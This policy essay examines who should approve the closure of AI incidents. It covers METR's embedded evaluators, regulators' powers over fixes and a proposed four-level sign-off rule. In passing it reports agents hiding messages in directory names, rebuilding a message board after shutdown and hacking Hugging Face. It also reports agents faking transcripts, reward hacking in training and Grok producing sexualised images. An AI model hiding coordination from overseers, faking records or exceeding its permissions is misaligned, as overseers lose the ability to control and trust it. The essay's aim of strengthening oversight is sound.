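METR's arrangements with Anthropic changed considerably during 2026. METR takes no fee from AI companies for assessments like these, though it accepts free use of their models. The table compares the terms of its work at the two companies.

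| METR's work | Access | What the company could redact | Veto over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, published 26 August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, interviews; no access to the main model | Any non-public information | None in the published terms |
| Review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any part | Yes, but not used |
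| Team inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Similar to an employee's | Certain sensitive findings | None |
| Assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published 5 November | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information | None in the published terms |

None of these arrangements gives METR the power to keep an incident open or to stop a company resuming work.

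The October review came out after the new team arrived but followed older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but no conclusions after hearing from the company. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers write it knowing that the company could block it. It also limits what readers can infer from published reviews, since they can't know whether the company blocked others.

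Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company gave up its veto over publication of their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they use company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

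In the November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic used its right to redact to withhold most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but outsiders now have to take METR's word for the estimate.

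According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can at least tell when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. Financial auditors checking a repaired weakness follow a stricter rule and give no opinion if the company restricts their work.

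Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced in September that METR had also agreed to investigate the company's own cybersecurity incidents. On 5 December, METR's front page featured its OpenAI investigation and its November assessment, but no report on these incidents. Three months is not especially long for work that METR expects to take weeks or months. However, Anthropic did not wait for METR's findings and had restarted most of the paused work by the end of August. An investigation that ends after work has resumed can still lead the company to reopen an incident, but only if someone there agrees.

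### The dispute over METR's independence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, citing METR's ties to Anthropic, its reliance on free computing, its size and its lack of power.

Some of the ties are through charitable funders. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it supported the research centre that METR grew out of. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant this money for METR, but admits having no proof. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees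 of AI companies.

None of this shows that a funder has influenced a finding. The funding link is indirect, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it may manage without any one donor. But auditors' independence rules bar certain relationships outright because influence is so hard to prove, and METR would probably fail an equally strict test. It could partly address this objection by publishing a full list of its funders and their holdings in AI companies, and by keeping staff with close ties to a company off investigations of that company's incidents.

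The free computing seems a less serious problem in the OpenAI case. METR needed the credits to review the records, and it used about $400,000 worth, roughly 0.6% of the money it had just raised. But METR writes that companies have also given it tokens for its wider research and engineering, which could make it more dependent on those companies.

Gyges's complaint about size is hard to answer. METR has about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. It could not send that many to every frontier developer and still do its other work. More money will help, but people who can investigate a frontier model are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

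The most serious objection is that a company can withdraw METR's access. METR can't demand to see anything, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to invite it next time. During their work at OpenAI, METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

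METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and a slightly softer report may be worth accepting in exchange for access to the next serious incident. But experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people are poor judges of how much such pressures affect them, and although METR's investigators may be better judges, they can't easily show that they are.

METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written either review. But these disagreements probably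 did Anthropic little harm. A finding that kept a profitable model off the market for three months would test the relationship much more.

METR agrees with its critics that it has not conducted an audit, and it says it does not claim to provide meaningful oversight. The dispute is therefore partly about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. Anthropic could narrow this gap by signing a contract that guarantees METR access for several years and lets the company end it only for a stated reason, such as a serious leak. METR would still have no authority to reject a fix, but it could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access.

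Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, objects to talk of outside "verifying" and "auditing" for a different reason. Companies do not yet make structured claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a company has trained its models to do well on those tests.

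This is a strong argument against asking METR to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against asking an outsider to check that a company has fixed one specific fault. An outsider can test a claim such as "Our agents will no longer accept forbidden assignments from one another", at least roughly, if the company states in advance which situations the claim covers and how many failures it will tolerate. So the most useful thing a company can do after an incident, before calling in an outsider, is to write down exactly what it thinks it has fixed.

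### Who pays for outside investigators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what the company looks for in an evaluator. Evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including the ways tests can mislead, and independence, which means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators also need tests that other people can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models, which would give Hugging Face, the victim of an AI incident, a role in checking another developer.

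METR meets the rule on money better than the rule on operations. Its evaluators at Anthropic work in the company's offices, using its equipment and tools. Some of this is unavoidable, because a company can't safely let its most sensitive files leave the building. METR has also had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached, but an AI company could reasonably cite these incidents when deciding what evaluators may take off its premises.

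Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a more familiar problem. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a partnership led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, whose staff will test models and safeguards, assess alignment and report incidents, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share is about 14 times what METR raised in its six months of fundraising.

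A large firm can hire and train far more evaluators than a non-profit, which would ease the staff shortage. It is also less likely to depend on one client. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and may not want to be known for keeping popular models off the market. The individual evaluators are also more exposed to pressure from a client than the firm is. If most of Faculty's evaluation work comes from Anthropic, its managers will have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if losing the contract would barely affect Accenture as a whole.

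Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. It also writes that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." This leaves the decision to close an incident with the company, even when it pays outsiders to investigate.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund that chose the evaluator for each incident, much as the Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment of auditors. The company could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. It could still hinder a strict one by answering questions slowly or handing over a poor selection of records, so the fund would also need a rule on access. With only a few qualified evaluators, random assignment might mean choosing between two organisations, one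 of which already has staff inside the company.

Governments can also pay for investigators, as the UK does for its AI Security Institute. On 23 October 2026 the institute published a report on an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during the institute's tests, and Anthropic published a separate assessment alongside it. Two accounts from organisations with different interests are more useful than one, because readers can look for facts that only one account mentions.

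But the institute was not neutral in this case, because its decision to allow internet access had helped to cause the failure it was investigating. Allowing access was its standard practice at the time, though it has since stopped. The institute was therefore also the problem owner for that part of the fix. Public funding made it financially independent of Anthropic, but someone else should have judged whether its new test procedures were safe.

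## Regulators that decide whether a fix is adequate

The outside investigators who studied AI incidents in 2026 could criticise a company but could not make it wait. A government agency can have up to four powers over an incident: to be told that it happened, to demand a fix, to judge the fix, and to forbid resumption until the agency is satisfied. Many agencies have only some of these powers. An agency that can demand a fix but not judge it must take the company's word that it works. One that can judge a fix but not forbid resumption may reach its verdict while people are still using the faulty product.

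Most laws on frontier AI give governments little beyond the right to be told. Companies that make driving software already face all four powers.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes two months of meetings between the agency and Tesla. Tesla then filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023, with new software as the remedy.

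US carmakers design their own recall remedies and can issue them without NHTSA's approval. In April 2024 the agency closed an investigation of Tesla because the company had issued a recall, and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes that prompted concern. Owners also had to switch on part of the remedy, and drivers could easily switch it off again. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis lay behind the remedy.

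Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that a fix failed, because some cars would crash anyway. NHTSA's own test is better evidence. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that the agency covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The test checked only one feature in one condition, but an outsider chose it and compared the old software directly with the new.

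The recall statistics make the fix look much more successful. They count a car as "remedied" once it has the new software, whether or not the software works. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025.

NHTSA can therefore judge a fix. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that the agency can respond to a bad one by seeking another remedy or making Tesla limit where Autopilot works. But NHTSA judged the update after Tesla had sent it out, and drivers kept using Autopilot while the agency investigated.

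### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Waymo runs driverless taxis and owns its whole fleet, so it can install a fix in every car within days. In August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove past while its stop arm was still out, because the software classified them as being in the bus's way.

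NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, records that the company's Field Safety Committee chose on 30 October to issue a repair. Waymo validated the repair and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, so the recall registered a fix that Waymo had already approved. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

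The Austin school district disagreed. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that the updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, but that is less likely to explain Waymo's 20th citation of the school year, which Community Impact (2025) dates to 1 December. Waymo's recall report attributes only 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November.

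On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The school district reported another Waymo violation two days later, and Audacy reports another on 25 March, while children were boarding.

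Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, writes that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Yet the repair may have done what Waymo designed it to do, which was to stop the software from overriding its own decision to wait. In the January case, a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo had fixed one of at least two causes of a dangerous event, and the recall process let the company decide how narrowly to define the fault. The school district cared about whether cars passed buses, whatever the reason, but it had no power to keep the cars off the road.

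### California's bar on freeway driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can decide whether a fix is adequate, because driverless taxis need a state permit. It used this power only after Waymo had twice decided on its own to put its cars back on freeways.

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo's own committees imposed the restrictions and decided on the recall, and mentions no outside approval for the cars' return to freeways.

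The June software clearly didn't eliminate the problem, which came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. Outsiders don't know how many lane closures the cars met each month, so they can't tell whether the software reduced the rate of incidents.

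On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the bar will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere it offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV will decide when the cars can return to California's freeways, while Waymo will decide for the other three cities unless another authority steps in.

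Waymo also filed a federal recall covering 4,488 cars. It had no permanent fix by the end of November, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Earlier in the year, it had temporarily limited service in bad weather because of a flood-related fault. NHTSA accepted the recall report but told the company to file an amended one describing the permanent fix. Treating the restriction as temporary is sensible, since it only contains the problem.

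The DMV now has to decide what would count as a demonstration. If it wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closed lanes without a failure. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo can't collect these encounters on California freeways. It could use simulations, private tracks or freeways in other states. But the June software presumably passed Waymo's tests too, so the department should want the tests to include some closures that Waymo's engineers have not seen.

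### Grok's images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation in public posts to paying users. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures also applied to paying users.

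Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, often after a reporter had warned that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. On 27 and 28 January it complied with 29 of 43 requests. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, apparently because X had blocked them there, but the chatbot still made them in private.

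Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok almost at once, on 10 and 11 January respectively. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after its regulator accepted X's additional safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its measures. Indonesia also threatened to block Grok again if the violations continued. Both countries had the power to refuse, but a company's letter is weak evidence that a fix works. The Reuters results show that a few people with a phone could have checked the safeguards in an afternoon, although they don't show that the safeguards failed in Asia, because the reporters were in the United States and Britain.

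Other regulators moved more slowly and left the service running. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission on 26 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing the images. These bodies could demand changes and eventually impose penalties, but X did not need their approval to say it had acted.

### What the laws on frontier models require

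The EU's AI Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to a national authority, investigate it and take corrective action. They usually have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. AI companies should follow this rule everywhere, because a hasty fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

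The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a recall. These rules have little effect yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. Under the voluntary code of practice, the developer can treat an incident as resolved without the AI Office's agreement. It can also delay its final report by waiting to treat the incident as resolved.

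The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can still intervene. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for these models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures under Article 93, and it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

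That declaration comes closest, of anything in these laws, to having someone other than the developer close an incident. But it happens only if the Commission opens a case, and most incidents will never lead to one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a fix, judge whether one is adequate or keep a model offline. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the developer's own published safety framework. A developer could therefore write into its framework that someone outside the product team must approve the closure of serious incidents, and the attorney general could sue if it ignored that promise. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish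 the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act will be similar when it takes effect in January 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that prohibition. Neither state requires anyone other than the developer to approve closing an incident, and the EU does not routinely require it either.

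### A bank that could not grow

The Federal Reserve used all four powers on Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Fed ordered the bank to improve its governance and risk management, and barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had done so. The bank had to submit plans that the Fed found acceptable, carry them out, and have outsiders review the results, but the Fed kept the decision to lift the cap.

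The original order called for the outside review by the end of September 2018, but the Fed did not remove the cap until 3 June 2025. The bank kept serving customers throughout, and in April 2020 the Fed loosened the cap so the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses. An AI regulator could copy this design. In the clinic case, it could let the coding agent keep working for existing customers on test databases but bar new customers until outsiders had checked the repair. The company would have a strong reason to finish the work, and the clinics would lose little.

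It is hard to tell from outside how much of the seven-year delay was due to the bank and how much to the Fed's caution. The Fed has since become more willing to rely on banks' own checks. Its Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles, published in November 2025, tells examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit to confirm that it has fixed a problem, instead of repeating the work, if they have rated that audit function satisfactory. This is reasonable where examiners have tested the auditors over many years. No regulator has yet rated an internal audit team at a frontier AI company, so an AI regulator that relied on one from the start would be trusting auditors it had not tested.

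### Grades without enforcement

The NTSB can judge a fix but cannot require one. When it finishes an investigation, it sends safety recommendations to regulators, companies and others, and grades their responses in public. While a recommendation is open, the board can rate the response acceptable or unacceptable based on progress so far. It can then close the recommendation as "Acceptable Action" or "Unacceptable Action".

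This last grade is unusual because it lets the board close a file while recording that the problem remains. AI companies could make the same distinction in their incident records, where a ticket marked "closed" normally implies that the fault is gone, even if the team has only stopped working on it.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) notes that transport companies typically adopt the NTSB's recommendations. But a company can ignore them. After a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers in 2017 to prevent drivers from using automated steering in conditions it was not designed for. Five replied, but in October 2021 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had still not formally responded. NHTSA's 2024 inquiry into the Autopilot recall was partly about drivers using the system in such conditions.

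The table shows which powers each body has in practice.

| Body or law | Be told | Demand a fix | Judge the fix | Forbid resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually after release | Can seek limits on use |
| California DMV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | If the Commission opens a case | If the Commission opens a case | If the Commission opens a case |
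| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| Federal Reserve, Wells Fargo | Yes | Yes | Yes, with outside reviewers | Growth only |
| NTSB | Yes | No | Yes, in public | No |

### Proposals for AI

Dario Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline mainly concerns future models rather than past incidents, but a government that could block risky training could presumably also keep a training run paused until it saw evidence of a fix.

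*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, say, a major cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could coordinate containment, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

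This definition would also give the approver a clear question to answer, which is whether the evidence supports the weakened claim again. But Ortega's three phases don't include a decision to let the system resume, so someone would have to add one. The proposal covers only publicly deployed models, though Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased model, so without that extension the proposal would not have covered them. It also wouldn't cover the lost veterinary records, because it deals only with extreme threats.

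An accident board would investigate incidents but not regulate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the NTSB. Such a board could compare incidents across companies and grade each company's response, which no company can do for its competitors. It would be too slow to decide whether a product may resume next week. Koopman expects the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to finish its final report on Waymo and the school buses.

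### Objections to state sign-off

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large companies will shape rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. This objection is stronger against requirements for every new model than against a regulator's power over incidents, which costs a company little until something goes wrong. Capture can also mean that a regulator adopts the views of the industry it oversees, as critics said of the agency that let Boeing's employees certify the 737 MAX. Publishing the evidence behind each approval would make this second kind of capture easier to detect.

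Regulators may also know too little to judge a fix. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, warns that transparency rules assume regulators have the expertise to interpret disclosures and the legal authority to act on them, which they rarely do. The Davis-Besse reactor stayed open partly because its regulator, despite having ample authority, relied on bad information and a flawed risk estimate. A regulator can have outsiders review the fix, as the Fed did with Wells Fargo, and make the final decision itself, but it would still need a few people able to recognise a weak review.

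Delay does more harm when the product does some good. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. If that were true on freeways, passengers who switched to human drivers because of California's order would face more danger, while construction workers would face less. A regulator blamed only for accidents would have little reason to consider the danger to those passengers. It would help to set the pass mark in advance, limit how long the regulator may take to decide, and restrict only the faulty function, as California did by leaving Waymo's cars on city streets.

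Finally, a government could use the power for political purposes, by keeping a disfavoured company's model offline or approving a favoured company's weak fix. It can also abolish a reviewer. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order to study major computer break-ins, published a harsh report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. A statute could give an AI accident board more protection than an executive order, for example by giving members fixed terms. The law should also require a regulator that can forbid resumption to give written reasons tied to the incident, and should let the company appeal quickly to a court.

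## How much independence each kind of incident needs

No regulator could approve every repair to an AI system, and most repairs don't need a regulator's approval. Industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508 already require assessors to be more independent as the possible harm increases. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, a colleague could sign off on most of them, and only a few would go to an outsider with the power to refuse.

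Existing proposals differ on when outsiders should be involved. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that recovery may need substantial outside involvement when an incident is both severe and likely to occur in other companies' models. Ortega would give a government agency authority over extreme threats only, and Xiyue would leave decisions about acceptable costs to officials. The rule proposed here also covers small incidents. Nobody has tested it, and the boundaries between its levels are matters of judgement.

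### A rule with four levels

The starting level should depend on how severe the harm would be if the fix failed, which may be much worse than the harm so far. Minor harm, such as a lost afternoon's work, starts at level 1. Serious harm, such as an injury or the loss of important records, starts at level 2. Deaths, or a break-in at systems that many other people rely on, start at level 3.

The incident then moves up one level if at least two of these statements are true:

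- Nobody can undo the harm.
- The harm falls mainly on people outside the company.
- Nobody has shown what caused the failure.

The required level of independence rises only if at least two of the statements are true. Nearly every incident involving customers harms outsiders, and engineers can seldom be sure why a neural network misbehaved. If either fact alone raised the level, outsiders would have to review almost everything.

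| Level | Who tests the fix | Who can close the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fixer and a colleague who took no part in the fix | That colleague |
| 2 | A separate internal unit | The head of that unit, whom the problem owner cannot overrule |
| 3 | An outside verifier | A senior person at the company with no responsibility for the failed system |
| 4 | An outside verifier | An outside approver |

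At level 3, the company may close an incident against the verifier's advice, but it must publish its reasons. The internal unit should choose the level, because a problem owner would be tempted to choose a low one.

A company can also lower the level by making failures less harmful. If it keeps a copy for 30 days of everything the agent deletes, it can undo most of the harm.

### What the rule has to specify

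At levels 1 and 2, the head of the internal unit should choose the reviewer. At levels 3 and 4, a common fund or a public body should choose the reviewer from a list and pay a fixed fee in advance. A bipartisan bill described by Reuters (2026) would have the US Department of Commerce accredit security auditors for the most powerful models. Accreditation would keep out some incompetent auditors but would not be enough, because Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified too.

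The access METR proposed in July is a sensible minimum for levels 3 and 4 when the cause may lie in training. It includes models, transcripts, interviews and searches of the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A level 1 reviewer may need only the logs and the original files. Reviewers at every level need some records that the agent could not edit. In the OpenAI investigation, METR found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

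Before anyone tests the fix, the problem owner should write down what it claims to have fixed, and the reviewer should set the number of runs and the pass mark. The reviewer should also run the test on the unrepaired system, to check that the test can distinguish it from the repaired one.

The closure record should state who decided to close the incident, when and on what evidence, and include any objection in the objector's own words. It should also list earlier warnings about the same system and who dismissed them.

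A deadline of two working days might be enough at level 1, and ten at level 2. Outside reviews take longer. For example, Anthropic and METR agreed on an initial eight weeks, which they can extend, for the investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the company should be able to ask for a replacement, but it should not treat silence as approval.

A team that thinks a reviewer was wrong to refuse sign-off should be able to appeal to someone at the next level up. At level 4, the appeal should go to a court or an independent panel. A reviewer whom managers have overruled or pressured needs the same right to appeal.

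A case should reopen automatically if a similar failure occurs by any route, a re-test fails, a later change removes the fix, or it emerges that the reviewer did not see important records. It should also reopen if the diagnosis is withdrawn, because the fix may have addressed the wrong cause.

### Three incidents under the rule

In the clinic case, the lost records are serious harm, so the incident starts at level 2. The harm falls on outsiders and at first nobody knows the cause, so it moves up to level 3. An outside software-testing firm would write new deletion tasks, and the company's chief risk officer would decide whether to close the incident. Without the rule, the product team could close it alone, perhaps without testing a script. Before seeing the results, the chief risk officer should also ask some customers what failure rate they would accept. If the company started keeping recoverable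 copies and its engineers demonstrated the cause by experiment, the incident would drop to level 2.

A flawed training environment usually needs less independence. If someone finds a loophole in the scoring before any model has trained on the environment, a colleague can try to exploit the repaired version and sign off at level 1. Once a model has trained on the environment, closing the loophole does not remove what the model has learned, so someone outside the training teams should compare the model with an earlier copy and sign off at level 2. Going back to the earlier copy is sometimes the best fix. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, then changed the environments before continuing.

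The rule would have changed little about how Anthropic re-certified repaired environments after its spring freeze. But dismissing a flag would have counted as closing an incident, so it would have needed a second signature.

The attack on Hugging Face involved two decisions about resuming work, and the earlier one shows a weakness in any graded rule. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents overloaded the company's internal software store on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and its staff blocked a route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the store, which also erased the agents' message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

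In late May, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. To them, the incident would have looked like damage to OpenAI's own systems with an unclear cause. That is level 2 at most, so no outsider would have had to approve the restart.

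A level 2 reviewer might still have prevented the attack. The list of earlier warnings should have included the May sightings, and the reviewer could have run the same tasks against a sealed copy of the rebuilt store. OpenAI's timeline dates the rebuilt store and the new message board to the same day, so a short trial might have been enough. But the agents hid their messages in directory names, and a reviewer who wasn't looking for them could easily have missed them.

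After the attack, the incident would have been at level 4 because it affected systems many people rely on, it harmed outsiders, and nobody could take back the stolen data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. By 26 August some research was resuming, but the largest planned training run remained on hold. Under the rule, an outside approver would have examined the repair plan, which METR's investigation did not cover, before similar models could attempt hacking tasks again.

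The United States has no obvious body to do this. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack, and they call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. A proposed "AI Kill Switch Act" would let federal authorities halt models, but the authorities would still need people who can judge when to restart them. Until such a body exists, a company could sign a contract giving a panel of outsiders the power to refuse a restart. A court might enforce the contract, but the company could decline to renew it.

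### Emergencies and provisional closure

None of these reviews should delay containment, but only the approver should be able to lift it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because staff who are unsure have to pause.

An emergency fix can also go live at once if the restrictions stay in place. The clinic agent's new prompt could go to every customer that evening, with bulk deletion still off. It would probably help and could do little damage if it failed.

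If the company cannot collect enough evidence while the activity is fully stopped, the approver can grant a *provisional closure*, which lets limited work resume until a fixed date while the company gathers specified evidence. In the clinic case, if the company turned deletion back on for a tenth of its traffic, or 5,000 sessions a day, it would need 120 days to collect the required 600,000 clean sessions. It should keep recoverable copies throughout, because customers would be taking part in the test.

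A provisional closure risks becoming permanent. Customers start to depend on the feature, the engineers move to other work, and the missing evidence seems less important with each month that passes without another incident. Drug regulators have had a similar problem. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker complete another trial. That trial, reported in 2019, failed to show a benefit, but the agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

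AI companies already restart work on temporary terms. Anthropic resumed its internal cyber evaluations in August under what it called "preliminary measures", with no published expiry date. It would be safer for the permission to lapse automatically, so that the feature switches off unless someone acts. The original approver could renew the permission once, and further renewals would need approval from the next level up. Companies should also publish how many provisional closures they have and how old they are.

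### Objections

#### Delay can be unsafe

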